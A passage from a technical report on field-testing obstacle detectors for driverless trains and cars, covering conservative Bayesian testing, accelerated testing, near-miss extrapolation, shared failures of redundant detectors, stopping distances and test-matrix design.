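| Initial confidence in the design goal | Miles without a death | Encounters without a miss |
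| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million | 258 |
| 50% | 273 million | 148 |
| 90% | 69 million | 38 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

If the assessor starts with 50% confidence, the method gives almost the same answers as the ordinary calculation. At 90%, it cuts the test by about three quarters, and at 95% no test is necessary because the assessor already has the required confidence. The saving comes entirely from this initial belief, so the method is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

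Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a relatively simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify in the usual way. This is reasonable for a function that brings a vehicle to a safe stop after a computer fault, but much less convincing for a learned detector. Before field testing, the evidence for a learned detector comes mainly from benchmarks and simulations, and their weaknesses are the reason for the field test.

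Demonstrating the hourly target through field testing is impractical even with strong initial confidence in the detector. If testers began 90% confident that a freight train's detector was 100 times better than required, they would still need about 7.5 million failure-free hours, or 860 years for one train.

The conservative method also requires much more testing once failures occur. To show that autonomous cars have a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers, the RAND method requires about 5 billion miles. If 43 people died during the test, the conservative method would require about 79 billion miles, even with 90% initial confidence.

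Zhao and colleagues extend the method to software updates and new places. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles the old version needed because the assessor has no direct confidence in the new version's design, only a belief about how it compares with the old one.

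### Making rare events more common

Accelerated testing exposes a vehicle to dangerous situations much more often than ordinary traffic would, then corrects the result for their true frequency. This relies on a statistical technique called importance sampling. If a dangerous manoeuvre occurs once in 10,000 drives on real roads but once in ten drives in the test, each resulting crash in the test counts as a thousandth of a crash.

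*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that adding a few hostile manoeuvres to otherwise normal traffic could greatly reduce the test distance without biasing the result. Deciding which vehicle should do what, and when, is difficult. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to make these choices. Almost all moments of driving are uneventful, so they removed the uneventful ones from the training data and kept only those that could lead to a crash.

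In Feng and colleagues' simulation of a two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives of 400 m in ordinary simulated traffic and an average of 91,000 with the accelerated method, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes occurred in 0.000016% of the ordinary drives and 0.32% of the accelerated ones. After weighting, the two methods gave the same estimate.

This agreement shows that the weighting works within the simulation. The estimate applies to real roads only if the traffic model gives every manoeuvre its true frequency. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* states that such testing requires an accurate simulator and notes that people may drive differently near an autonomous car. If real drivers make a dangerous manoeuvre three times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from that manoeuvre will be only a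 third of the true rate.

The method also tests driving decisions more than perception. Feng and colleagues drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. The car had to react to them, but its sensors had no physical vehicles to detect, so the result does not show how often a camera would miss a vehicle in fog.

A railway can apply the same principle with real obstacles. Suppose 1% of encounters in service occur in heavy fog, where the component misses 20% of obstacles, and it misses 0.1% in all other conditions. In 300 encounters chosen at random, only about three would be in fog. A team could instead stage 150 in fog and 150 in other conditions, estimate each miss rate separately and combine them in the weighted sum introduced earlier:

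0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.3%.

If fog actually accounts for 3% of encounters, the overall miss rate is 0.7%, more than twice as high. The team would need weather and operating records to set the weights, because the staged test doesn't show how common each condition is.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so researchers use them to estimate how often collisions would occur. The usual measure is time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, and it is zero in a crash.

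*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how researchers use extreme value theory to estimate crash frequency. They select the encounters in which the time to collision fell below a threshold, fit a curve to the most extreme of them, and extend it to zero, the point of collision. The technique needs no crash records, and the paper cites earlier studies in which it predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression did.

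The commonly used curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. If u is the threshold, σ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as they become more severe, and ξ describes the shape of the tail, then the probability that a near miss becomes a crash is

(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

which becomes e^(−u/σ) when ξ is zero. As an illustration, suppose a vehicle has 200 encounters with a time to collision below 2 seconds in 1,000 hours, and the fitted σ is 0.4 seconds. The estimated crash rate then depends heavily on ξ:

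| Shape ξ | Share of near misses that become crashes | Estimated crash frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | One per 5,100 hours |
| 0 | 0.7% | One per 740 hours |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | One per 290 hours |

With 200 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the data could not clearly distinguish these three values, even though the highest crash rate is almost 18 times the lowest. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), which applies extreme value theory to data from Waymo's sensors, also stresses the need for an adequate sample. A train on a quiet line might take years to have 200 near misses.

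The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the same events as near misses. This is plausible when two drivers brake late at a junction, but it is often wrong for perception failures. Suppose a component first reports a mannequin at an average distance of 50 m, with a standard deviation of 5 m, and the train must begin braking by 20 m. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the chance of a late report is about one in a billion. But a person whose clothing blends into the ballast may not be detected at all, and the distances measured for the visible mannequin contain no evidence of that failure.

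Testers can also count interventions by the safety driver instead of crashes. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues advise against using a falling intervention rate as evidence of safety, because the rate can also fall when drivers become complacent or when companies work on reducing interventions rather than danger.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of near-miss methods, describes studies by Anis and colleagues that estimated crash risk in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from the perception data of autonomous vehicles. Such data can reveal risky traffic, but a vehicle cannot calculate the time to collision with a person it has not detected, so a near miss caused by a missed detection would be absent from the vehicle's own record.

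## Can redundant detectors make up for limited field evidence?

Redundant detectors can make up for limited field evidence only if they seldom miss the same obstacle. If their misses are independent, several mediocre detectors together can meet a very strict target. But in measurements on road scenes, different detectors and sensors often missed the same objects, so a railway has to measure joint misses instead of multiplying separate miss rates.

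### The case for redundancy

Gleirscher and colleagues argue that tests on an image database, combined with redundancy, can show that a driverless freight train meets the target of one missed obstacle in 10 million hours. Their design is for trains running at up to 120 km/h and uses cameras as its only sensors. A camera and image recognition software form a channel. Two channels and a voter, which combines their outputs, form a module. Three modules and another voter form the whole system.

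The paper assumes that a train meets an obstacle or degraded sensor data, such as images in dense fog, twice a day. To meet the target, the system can then miss only about one in 830,000 of these events. Demonstrating that directly would take about 2.5 million encounters without a miss. But if all six channels fail independently, each can miss one obstacle in ten and the system still meets the target, because 0.1⁶ is one in a million. By the formula in the previous section, 29 independent encounters without a miss would support that miss rate for a channel.

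### From fault tree to hazard rate

The analysis begins with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Here the event is that a module reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. This can happen if both channels miss the obstacle, or if one misses it and the voter mishandles the disagreement. Gleirscher and colleagues assume developers have removed systematic faults from the ordinary hardware and software by working to SIL4. The remaining causes are random hardware faults and obstacles the detectors do not recognise.

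The next step is a statistical test for kinds of obstacle that a channel misses. Engineers sort the images that the neural network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing. For conventional software, a class consists of the images that follow the same path through the program.

Engineers then draw images at random from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every class has appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many draws it takes to complete a set. If an image belongs to class i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

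E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx.

Seeing all of ten equally common classes takes about 29 draws on average. If an eleventh class that the network always misses made up 0.1% of the database, engineers would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the extended test finds no such class, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the known classes are complete. But the test rules out only missed classes at least as common as the one assumed. It also needs about as many images as the ordinary formula requires for a miss rate of 0.1%, although images are much cheaper than staged encounters.

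Engineers must then show that the two channels in a module fail independently. The channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring, and no communication link. One uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing without AI. To check that the two programs evaluate images differently, engineers run both on the same images and identify the pixels that were essential to each result. They then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels are statistically associated. If the test shows a dependence, they retrain or redesign the network.

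A Markov model then combines the fault probabilities by representing the module as a series of states, from sensing to voting, with a rate for each correct or faulty step between them. The two channels' miss rates are left as variables so that engineers can insert measured values later. Gleirscher and colleagues found that sensor and voter faults hardly affect the result, and that a module's miss probability is practically the product of its channels' miss probabilities. They assume 4% for each channel, because published results suggest that image classifiers still miss at least 2%. The module's miss probability is therefore about 0.04², or 0.0016.

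In the last step, three modules with different training and software report to another voter. If they too are independent, the engineers can cube the module's miss probability:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

| System | Probability of missing an obstacle or degraded data | Misses per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 0.0000004% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
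| Freight target | 0.00012% | 10⁻⁷ |

The result is almost 300 times better than the target. For a single module, the paper reports 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The reported figure is closer to what one event a day would give. This discrepancy does not affect the final result, which Gleirscher and colleagues calculate with two events a day.

The calculation shows what such a design could achieve if its assumptions hold. The paper describes the image and independence tests but reports no results from applying them to a real detector.

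### Voting and false alarms

The voters in this design always use the safer report, so any of the six channels can stop the train. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report that the track is clear.

Other voting rules give a different balance between missed obstacles and false alarms. The table compares three rules for three independent detectors, each of which misses 4% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks on a clear track.

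| Detectors needed to stop the train | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 0.006% | 3.0% |
| At least two | 0.47% | 0.03% |
| All three | 11.5% | 0.0001% |

Braking whenever any channel reports an obstacle misses the fewest obstacles, but with six such channels the false alarm rate would be almost 6%. Gleirscher and colleagues model only cases with an obstacle or degraded data, so they do not estimate how often the train would brake on a clear track. An operator might respond to frequent false alarms by making each channel less sensitive, which would raise the miss rates used in the calculation.

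### What happens when detectors share their misses?

A common-cause failure is one condition that makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. Suppose a fraction β of one module's misses is common to all three modules and the rest are independent. With λ events per hour and a module miss probability of m, the hazard rate is approximately

H = λ[βm + ((1 − β)m)³].

| Share of misses common to all three modules | Misses per hour | Compared with the target |
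| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 times |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times |

If the modules share only 1% of their misses, the system fails 13 times as often as the target allows. If a line has few obstacles, with one event per 1,000 hours instead of two a day, the modules could share about 6% of their misses and still meet the target.

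This is a form of the beta-factor model, which engineers commonly use for dependent failures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that the dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures. It suggests using different sensor types and separate training data to support the independence assumption, but these measures do not show how large β is.

Detectors can fail together without sharing a fault, because some obstacles are hard for all of them. Suppose every detector misses 31% of obstacles in the hardest tenth of encounters and 1% in the rest. Each detector's average miss rate is still 4%. Even if the detectors fail independently within the hard encounters and within the rest, all six miss the obstacle in about 0.009% of encounters. That gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, or 74 times the target.

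The proposed chi-squared test could fail to detect this problem because it compares the pixels the channels use, not the obstacles they miss. Two channels may rely on different parts of an image and still both miss a person in dark clothing at night because the contrast is too low for either. Finding no association also does not prove that there is none, and even a very weak association matters here.

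Conventional software has the same problem. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together, and it concludes that engineers must measure diversity instead of assuming it. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They would therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600, which allows a safety case to account for systematic errors left by machine learning.

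### Does the database contain the obstacles met in service?

The coupon-collector test assumes a large database from which engineers can draw independent images. Its confidence level applies to the obstacles in that database. Suppose fallen branches make up 5% of obstacles on a line but only 0.01% of the images. After 3,000 draws, the chance that no branch has appeared is still 74%. If the database contains no branches, engineers cannot discover that the detector misses them by drawing more images.

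Building a representative database is difficult. The risk assessment builds on a train controller by Haxthausen and colleagues, who acknowledge that perception problems are hard to anticipate because situations on an open line are so varied. Many images in the public railway datasets described earlier come from the same recordings, so samples drawn from them would not be independent.

A shared training database can also give all six channels the same weakness. If every developer trains on images of people in reflective vests, the networks may all miss someone in dark clothing, even if they have different designs. Test images from the same source will not reveal the problem. Engineers can reduce this risk by collecting separate training sets, but they need recordings of obstacles from service to check whether the test database represents the line.

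### How often do different detectors fail together?

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors in the CARLA simulator. They ran up to five different detectors on images from one camera, and one detector on images from up to five cameras mounted within 60 cm of the centre camera. The table gives the average share of objects on which every detector or camera view produced an error.

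| Number combined | Different detectors, same camera | Same detector, different cameras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

Adding different detectors helped more than adding cameras, but each addition helped less than the one before. If five detectors each had an error rate of about 20% and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only about 0.03% of objects.

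Nagao and Machida also tested all 35 combinations of three detectors from a group of seven. The best combination had a shared error rate of 5.35%. Its pairwise results imply that the three detectors had individual error rates of about 17%, 20% and 22%. If their errors were independent, the shared rate would be about 0.75%, roughly a seventh of the measured rate. Between a quarter and a third of each detector's errors were common to all three. Three versions of the YOLO detector had a shared error rate of 13.1%, which suggests that similar designs make more of the same errors.

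No voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes. Choosing the detectors with the highest combined benchmark score may not minimise these shared errors. One combination had the highest mean average precision when a report from any one detector was enough, but its detectors shared 6.1% of errors, more than those in the combination with the lowest proportion.

The errors in this study include false positives, so the figures are not joint miss rates. The figures also come from single images in a simulator. Each module on a freight train would have two channels. The obstacles a module still missed would tend to be harder to detect, so the modules might have a larger proportion of their misses in common.

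Different types of sensor also miss many of the same objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on real road scenes from *nuScenes* and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column of the table below is the product of the two detectors' separate miss rates.

| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
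| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Within 10 m, adding the camera reduced the miss rate from 15.6% to 5.2%, because the camera found two thirds of the objects that LiDAR missed. However, it missed the other third, and the freight calculation allows for missing only a fraction of 1% of them.

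Distance explains part of the overall dependence between the detectors' misses, because distant objects are harder for both sensors to detect. But within every distance band, the detectors still missed more objects together than they would have if their misses were independent. In one group of distant pedestrians with few LiDAR points, both detectors missed 82% of them.

These miss rates are high partly because the study counts a badly placed bounding box as a miss and includes objects that are far away or partly hidden. Cao and colleagues based these figures on one main pair of detectors and did not examine weather or light. Other detectors gave different rates but the same broad pattern. The study also counts objects in single frames, so it does not show how often both sensors would miss an obstacle throughout an encounter. The evidence is strong enough to reject the default assumption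 that the sensors miss objects independently, but not to supply a value of β for a train.

### Fog, snow and other types of sensor

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that bad weather is a common cause their design cannot avoid, but argue that the system can detect it. In dense fog, successive images look alike and contain no clear shapes, while snow or a sandstorm can look like white noise. They expect at least one of the two channels to detect this and report a fault, which makes the train stop. Their independence claim applies only when no such detectable condition is present.

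The reply is convincing for fog that hides the whole scene. It is weaker for thin fog, in which a camera still shows the nearby track clearly but not a person 200 m away. Neither channel would then have an obvious sign of a fault, and both could report a clear track. The Tesla crashes described earlier raise the same concern about unrecognised poor visibility. Stopping in every light mist would avoid the danger but make the train much less useful.

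They also suggest adding radar and LiDAR that shut down when they detect a fault, and combining the results of the sensors that still work. This should reduce joint misses because the sensors work on different physical principles. Radar is the more promising addition for fog, which weakens LiDAR as well as camera images. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as largely unaffected by poor light and resilient in bad weather. But water and dust on its surface can degrade it, and reflections can create false targets.

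Adding sensors does not remove every common cause of failure. A parked train or a curve may hide a person from all of them. They may also depend on the same clock, map or estimate of the track's position. If that estimate is wrong, the train may fail to stop even though all six channels detected a person on the track. A separate radar channel can protect against this failure only if it has its own means of locating the track.

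### What joint-failure data must a field test collect?

Redundancy can reduce field testing only if the test measures the dependence between channels. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways of reducing field tests for road vehicles and found no alternative that could fully replace them.

For every encounter, the test team should record when each channel first reported the obstacle consistently, and whether that left enough distance to stop. It must do this before the voters combine the reports, because if one channel detects a mannequin and the train stops, the final result looks perfect even though the other five missed it. Possenti and colleagues similarly note that combining sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it.

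The team also needs independent ground truth, because an obstacle that all the channels miss will not appear in any of their reports. It should keep the raw sensor data and record the weather, the light, and the components and training data that the channels share. Engineers can then investigate why channels failed together and test new software on the same encounter.

Suppose two channels each miss 40 obstacles in 1,000 varied encounters. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle about 1.6 times. If they both miss the same obstacle ten times, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A quarter of each channel's misses are then shared (95% confidence interval about 13% to 41%), and the module's miss rate is 1% instead of 0.16%. The team should make the same comparison across all six channels, because channels in different modules may share misses even if those within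 each module are independent.

Tests in difficult conditions provide more information about dependence because they produce more misses. 100 encounters in fog may reveal more shared failures than 1,000 in sunshine. Engineers can then combine the joint miss rates for each condition using the weighted sum introduced earlier.

Even so, a field test cannot confirm the low dependence between modules that the freight calculation requires. To show that no more than 0.075% of one module's misses are shared by both other modules, engineers would have to observe about 4,000 misses by that module without finding a shared one. At a miss rate of 0.16%, this would again take about 2.5 million encounters. A more practical test of 299 varied encounters without a joint miss would support an upper limit of 1% on the complete system's miss rate. At two events a day, that limit is 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour,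 about 8,300 times the freight target.

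## Which conditions, obstacles and faults should a field test cover?

A field test should cover the full distance the vehicle needs to stop, the obstacles and conditions it will meet in service, and faults in its equipment. A team cannot test every combination, so it has to choose combinations by risk and restrict operation to the conditions it tested.

### How far ahead must the component detect an obstacle?

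At a minimum, the component must report an obstacle at the vehicle's stopping distance, given earlier as D = vt + v²/2a. A train travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), with a delay of one second and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², covers 28 m before it brakes and 551 m while braking. It therefore needs 579 m to stop, plus an allowance for errors in the distance estimate and a gap in front of the obstacle.

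Stopping distance depends heavily on the brakes. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) calculates that a train travelling at 130 km/h needs 652 m to stop, assuming a deceleration of 1 m/s² and no delay. With 0.7 m/s² and a one-second delay, the same train would need about 968 m.

*LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) gives the range of LiDAR as 250 to 500 m. A train relying on LiDAR alone and braking at 0.7 m/s² could stop within 250 m from at most 65 km/h, and within 500 m from at most 93 km/h.

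Deceleration also changes along the line. On a slope, gravity adds or removes about 0.1 m/s² for each 1% of gradient. Rain, ice and fallen leaves reduce the grip between wheel and rail. The European Union's railway agency includes an adhesion factor and separate deceleration limits for slippery rails in its braking calculations (ERA, 2022). The table shows the effect at 100 km/h, assuming slippery rails reduce the deceleration to 0.5 m/s².

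| Track | Deceleration | Detection range needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level, dry | 0.7 m/s² | 579 m |
| 1% downhill, dry | 0.6 m/s² | 669 m |
| Level, slippery | 0.5 m/s² | 799 m |
| 1% downhill, slippery | 0.4 m/s² | 988 m |

A component that detects people at 600 m would be good enough on dry, level track but in none of the other three cases.

Road vehicles need much less distance to stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) mentions a minimum braking performance of 5 m/s² for buses and heavier goods vehicles. A coach that brakes at this rate from 100 km/h, with the same one-second delay, stops in 105 m, or in 156 m on a wet road that allows only 3 m/s².

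### Curves and moving obstacles

A long detection range is of little use if something blocks the view. Suppose a row of trees stands on the inside of a curve, at a distance m from the middle of the track. If the curve has radius R, the train can see about

S = √(8Rm)

along the track. With a radius of 1,000 m and trees 5 m from the middle of the track, that is 200 m, and the train could stop in time only from 58 km/h or less. To see 579 m past the same trees, it would need a curve with a radius of about 8.4 km. Hilltops also shorten the view. The team should therefore measure sight distances along the line before it chooses test sites.

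Moving obstacles require a wider view as well as a longer one. To stop in time, a train travelling at 100 km/h must start braking at least 21 seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle. At that point, a person walking at 1.4 m/s who would reach the track at the same moment as the train is still 29 m from the rails. The Dutch train slowed only for people within 1.5 m of the track. Braking for everyone within 29 m would be impractical near a town, so a train at this speed cannot avoid every collision with someone who walks onto the line.

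The train must detect an obstacle from further away if the obstacle is moving towards it. The train takes about 41 seconds to stop from 100 km/h, including the delay. A runaway wagon rolling towards it at 20 km/h covers 226 m in that time, so the train must detect the wagon from 805 m away to stop before they meet.

Detection that comes too late to prevent a collision can still save lives. Tagiew considers a car stranded on a level crossing, with a train approaching at 130 km/h and braking at 1 m/s². The train sounds its horn when it starts to brake, and the car's driver can hear it from up to 350 m away. If the train detects the car at 350 m, the driver has 11.5 seconds to get out before the train hits the car at about 88 km/h. If it detects the car at 100 m, the driver has less than 3 seconds. Testers should therefore record the detection distance in every encounter, even when the train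 could not have stopped.

### From the design domain to a test matrix

The operational design domain gives the first list of conditions to test. Engineers divide each part of it, such as light or weather, into a few levels. For a regional line with a speed limit of 100 km/h, the resulting test matrix might look like this:

| Factor | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Obstacle | Standing adult, crouching or lying person, child, road vehicle, fallen tree |
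| Distance at which it comes into view | 100, 250, 400 and 600 m |
| Light | Day, low sun, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Speed | 40, 70 and 100 km/h |
| Track | Straight, curve, switch |

Distance needs its own row because distant obstacles are harder to detect, as Guo and Rambach found in their railway tests. Such obstacles made up only a small part of their dataset, so a test team has to include them deliberately.

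Engineers can use a hazard analysis to find test conditions that they would miss from the design domain alone. They start from an accident and work back to its possible causes. For example, a train might hit a person because the perception component did not detect them, placed them on the neighbouring track or reported them too late. Engineers can therefore test with dark clothing at night, at switches and in curves, and in a busy station where the computer has many objects to process.

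*Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (Europe's Rail, 2023) describes 21 use cases in detail and can serve as a starting point for railways. Operators and manufacturers developed the use cases from 59 situations they evaluated. The use cases include livestock on the line, a person lying beside the track, flooding, fires, buckled rails and damaged overhead wires.

Train drivers already watch for several of these, even though they are not obstacles in the usual sense. According to Tagiew and Balaji, about 69% of a driver's tasks involve visual perception. The railway must decide which of these tasks the component will take over, test it on those, and assign the rest to other equipment or staff.

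Backgrounds also matter, because a person in brown clothing may stand out against a white platform wall but not against ballast or dead leaves. The team can vary the background between encounters without giving it a separate row, as long as they record which background they used.

### Choosing the obstacles

Five kinds of obstacle keep the matrix small, but a full list for an open line is longer:

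| Obstacle | Why it is a useful test |
| --- | --- |
| Adult in dark clothing | Lacks the reflective vest that makes a worker easy to see |
| Crouching person | May look like an animal or a box |
| Person lying between the rails | Has a low outline that may blend into the ballast |
| Child | Covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance |
| Track worker | May stay beside the track or step onto it |
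| Deer or cattle | May move in groups and change direction |
| Car or lorry | May be crossing normally or stuck |
| Fallen tree | May hang over the track without touching the ground |
| Rock or metal object | Can derail a train although it is small |
| Wagon or train | May be on the train's own track or the next one |

Railways have no agreed definition of an obstacle. Europe's Rail suggests a working definition of an object with a projected area of about 50 by 50 cm, but acknowledges that a fallen tree may not fit it. A person lying lengthwise between the rails may not fit it either, because from the train they appear about 50 cm wide but only about 25 cm high.

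The distance at which human drivers detect objects gives some idea of how small the test objects should be. Tagiew and Balaji cite Japanese field tests in which drivers looked for fluorescent cubes at night from a train running at 60 km/h. The drivers detected 40 cm cubes at a median of 250 m, 20 cm cubes at 175 m and 10 cm cubes at 50 m. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² needs 215 m to stop from 60 km/h, so a typical driver could have stopped in time for a 40 cm cube but not for a 20 cm one.

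The test must also check how the train reacts, because the reaction may depend on how the obstacle is labelled. In the use cases, the train always tries to stop for a person. For an animal, it sounds the horn and then reacts according to the animal's size. An optional rule lets the train continue at up to 50 km/h if it predicts that a collision would not be serious. A component could therefore detect a crouching person in good time but label them as a small animal, and the train could still hit them. To address this danger, Europe's Rail suggests a cautious default reaction to anything above a certain size.

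### Faults and awkward situations

Trains and road vehicles in service also have to cope with dirty lenses, failed sensors and outdated maps. A team may never see these problems during a short trial unless it creates them. All these tests should use dummies, because the point is to provoke a failure.

| Fault or situation | How to create it | Acceptable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dirt or water on a lens | Cover part of the lens with a marked film or spray it | The component reports a shorter range and the train slows |
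| Misaligned camera | Turn the camera by a small, known angle | The component reports the error before it assigns objects to the wrong track |
| Lost channel | Disconnect a sensor during an approach | The train slows or stops |
| Late output | Add a known delay to the detections | The train brakes earlier or rejects the old data |
| Wrong map | Load a copy with a missing slope or a misplaced switch | The component reports that the map and the sensor data disagree |
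| Low sun | Run towards the sun after sunrise or before sunset | The component reports a shorter range |
| Train on the next track | Park a train there with a dummy behind it | The train keeps going past the parked train but slows where its view is blocked |

Small faults have larger effects at long range. The 0.5° camera error described earlier would shift the estimated position of an object 579 m away by about 5 m, enough to make a person appear to be on the next track. To keep the error below half a metre at that distance, the camera must stay within about 0.05° of its correct direction.

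A wrong slope on the map is just as dangerous. ERTMS Users Group's *Gradient segmentation* (2024) explains that trains using the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises their speed, calculate their braking from a profile that divides the line into segments, each with its own gradient. If the profile showed a 1% downhill slope as level, a train at 100 km/h would start braking 579 m before an obstacle instead of 669 m, and would hit it at about 37 km/h.

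Europe's Rail would require the system to measure its remaining detection range when rain, a passing windscreen wiper, electrical interference or a failed sensor affects it. The team can check this by comparing the range the system reports with the distance at which it actually detects a dummy.

Another awkward case is an obstacle that disappears. In the Czech test plan described earlier, the train continues if the obstacle disappears before the train has stopped. This makes sense if a person has walked away, but they may have fallen or crouched below the camera's view. According to the plan from Europe's Rail, an obstacle that has disappeared from the sensors' view may still be under the train. A field test should therefore include one dummy that walks off the track and another that drops to the ground between the rails, and the train should continue only in the first case.

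The Czech plan also shows how a test can omit a difficult condition. Its use cases require the train to identify its own track at switches, but the planned test uses only simple track without switches. That is reasonable for an early demonstration, but a successful result would not show whether the component can identify the right track at switches, where it is most likely to choose the wrong one.

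### Level crossings and needless braking

Cars may legally cross the railway until the barriers close. In France and Germany, according to the Czech plan, crossings close about 20 to 30 seconds before the train arrives, and train drivers are not supposed to brake for cars that cross before then. But a train at 100 km/h reaches its last safe braking point 21 seconds before the crossing, or 29 seconds on slippery rails. Cars may therefore still be crossing normally when the decision whether to brake has to be made.

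The team should test the same crossing with a car that clears the track just before the barriers close and with a car that stops on the track. A component that brakes for neither car avoids needless stops but fails to respond to the one on the track. If it brakes for both, it would stop the train for ordinary traffic.

Other likely causes of needless braking are cars on a parallel road, passengers near a platform edge and animals in a field or garden. Europe's Rail has not yet defined how far from the track an animal must be before the train can ignore it, so the operator has to set that limit before the test.

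Even a tiny error rate per image can cause frequent stops. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If the software reported a false obstacle in one image in 100,000 and the train braked each time, it would brake needlessly about every 2.8 hours. Tagiew points out that many trains cannot release their emergency brakes until they have stopped completely, so one false report can also delay the trains behind.

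Staged encounters include too little ordinary running to measure the false-alarm rate well. The team needs long runs on clear track, with the same software and detection threshold as in the obstacle tests. Otherwise a developer could use a sensitive setting to find every dummy and a less sensitive one to avoid false alarms, even though no single setting does both.

### Why no test can cover every combination

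The matrix above has five obstacles, four distances, four light levels, four weather types, three speeds and three kinds of track, which make

5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 2,880 combinations.

Testing each combination once would take 480 hours at ten minutes per encounter. That might be feasible, but the team would have to wait for snow, fog and low sun to occur at the right place. One success per combination would also be weak evidence. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% would take the 299 encounters calculated earlier for each combination, or about 861,000 in total, which is more than 16 years of continuous testing. Adding five backgrounds and four sensor conditions would multiply the number of combinations by 20.

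Varying one factor at a time would be much quicker, but it can miss how two factors interact. Tagiew and Balaji cite German tests in which drivers looked for rectangles with a contrast of 30%. By day, the drivers detected both the 0.4 m² and the 2 m² rectangles from more than 750 m away. At night, they detected the smaller ones at a median of 60 m and the larger ones at 180 m. A team that compared the two sizes only by day might conclude that size did not matter.

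Pairwise coverage deals with this problem. It requires every level of one factor to appear at least once with every level of every other factor. A small example has two postures, two light levels and two kinds of track. They make eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Person | Light | Track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Standing | Day | Straight |
| 2 | Standing | Night | Curve |
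| 3 | Lying | Day | Curve |
| 4 | Lying | Night | Straight |

The full matrix contains 219 pairs. Covering them takes at least 20 encounters, because five obstacles and four distances alone make 20 pairs and each encounter covers only one of those. Twenty-five encounters are enough. To build a set of 25, engineers can number the levels of each factor from 0 to 4 and create one encounter for each combination of i and j, where i and j each run from 0 to 4. In each encounter, they set the six factors to levels i, j, i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j and i + 4j, subtracting 5 from any number above 4 until it is below 5. If a factor has fewer than five levels, they replace the surplus numbers with any of its levels.

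Pairwise coverage can still miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. A component that failed only for a person lying in a curve at night would pass all four tests in the small example. In the full matrix, obstacle, light and weather alone form 80 combinations, and 25 encounters can cover at most 25 of them. The Waymo crash with a utility pole required several conditions together, so a pairwise test could easily have missed that combination.

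Pairwise coverage is also better at finding faults that occur every time than faults that occur in one encounter out of 20. A set of 25 encounters is therefore useful for finding weaknesses early, but not for demonstrating a low miss rate.

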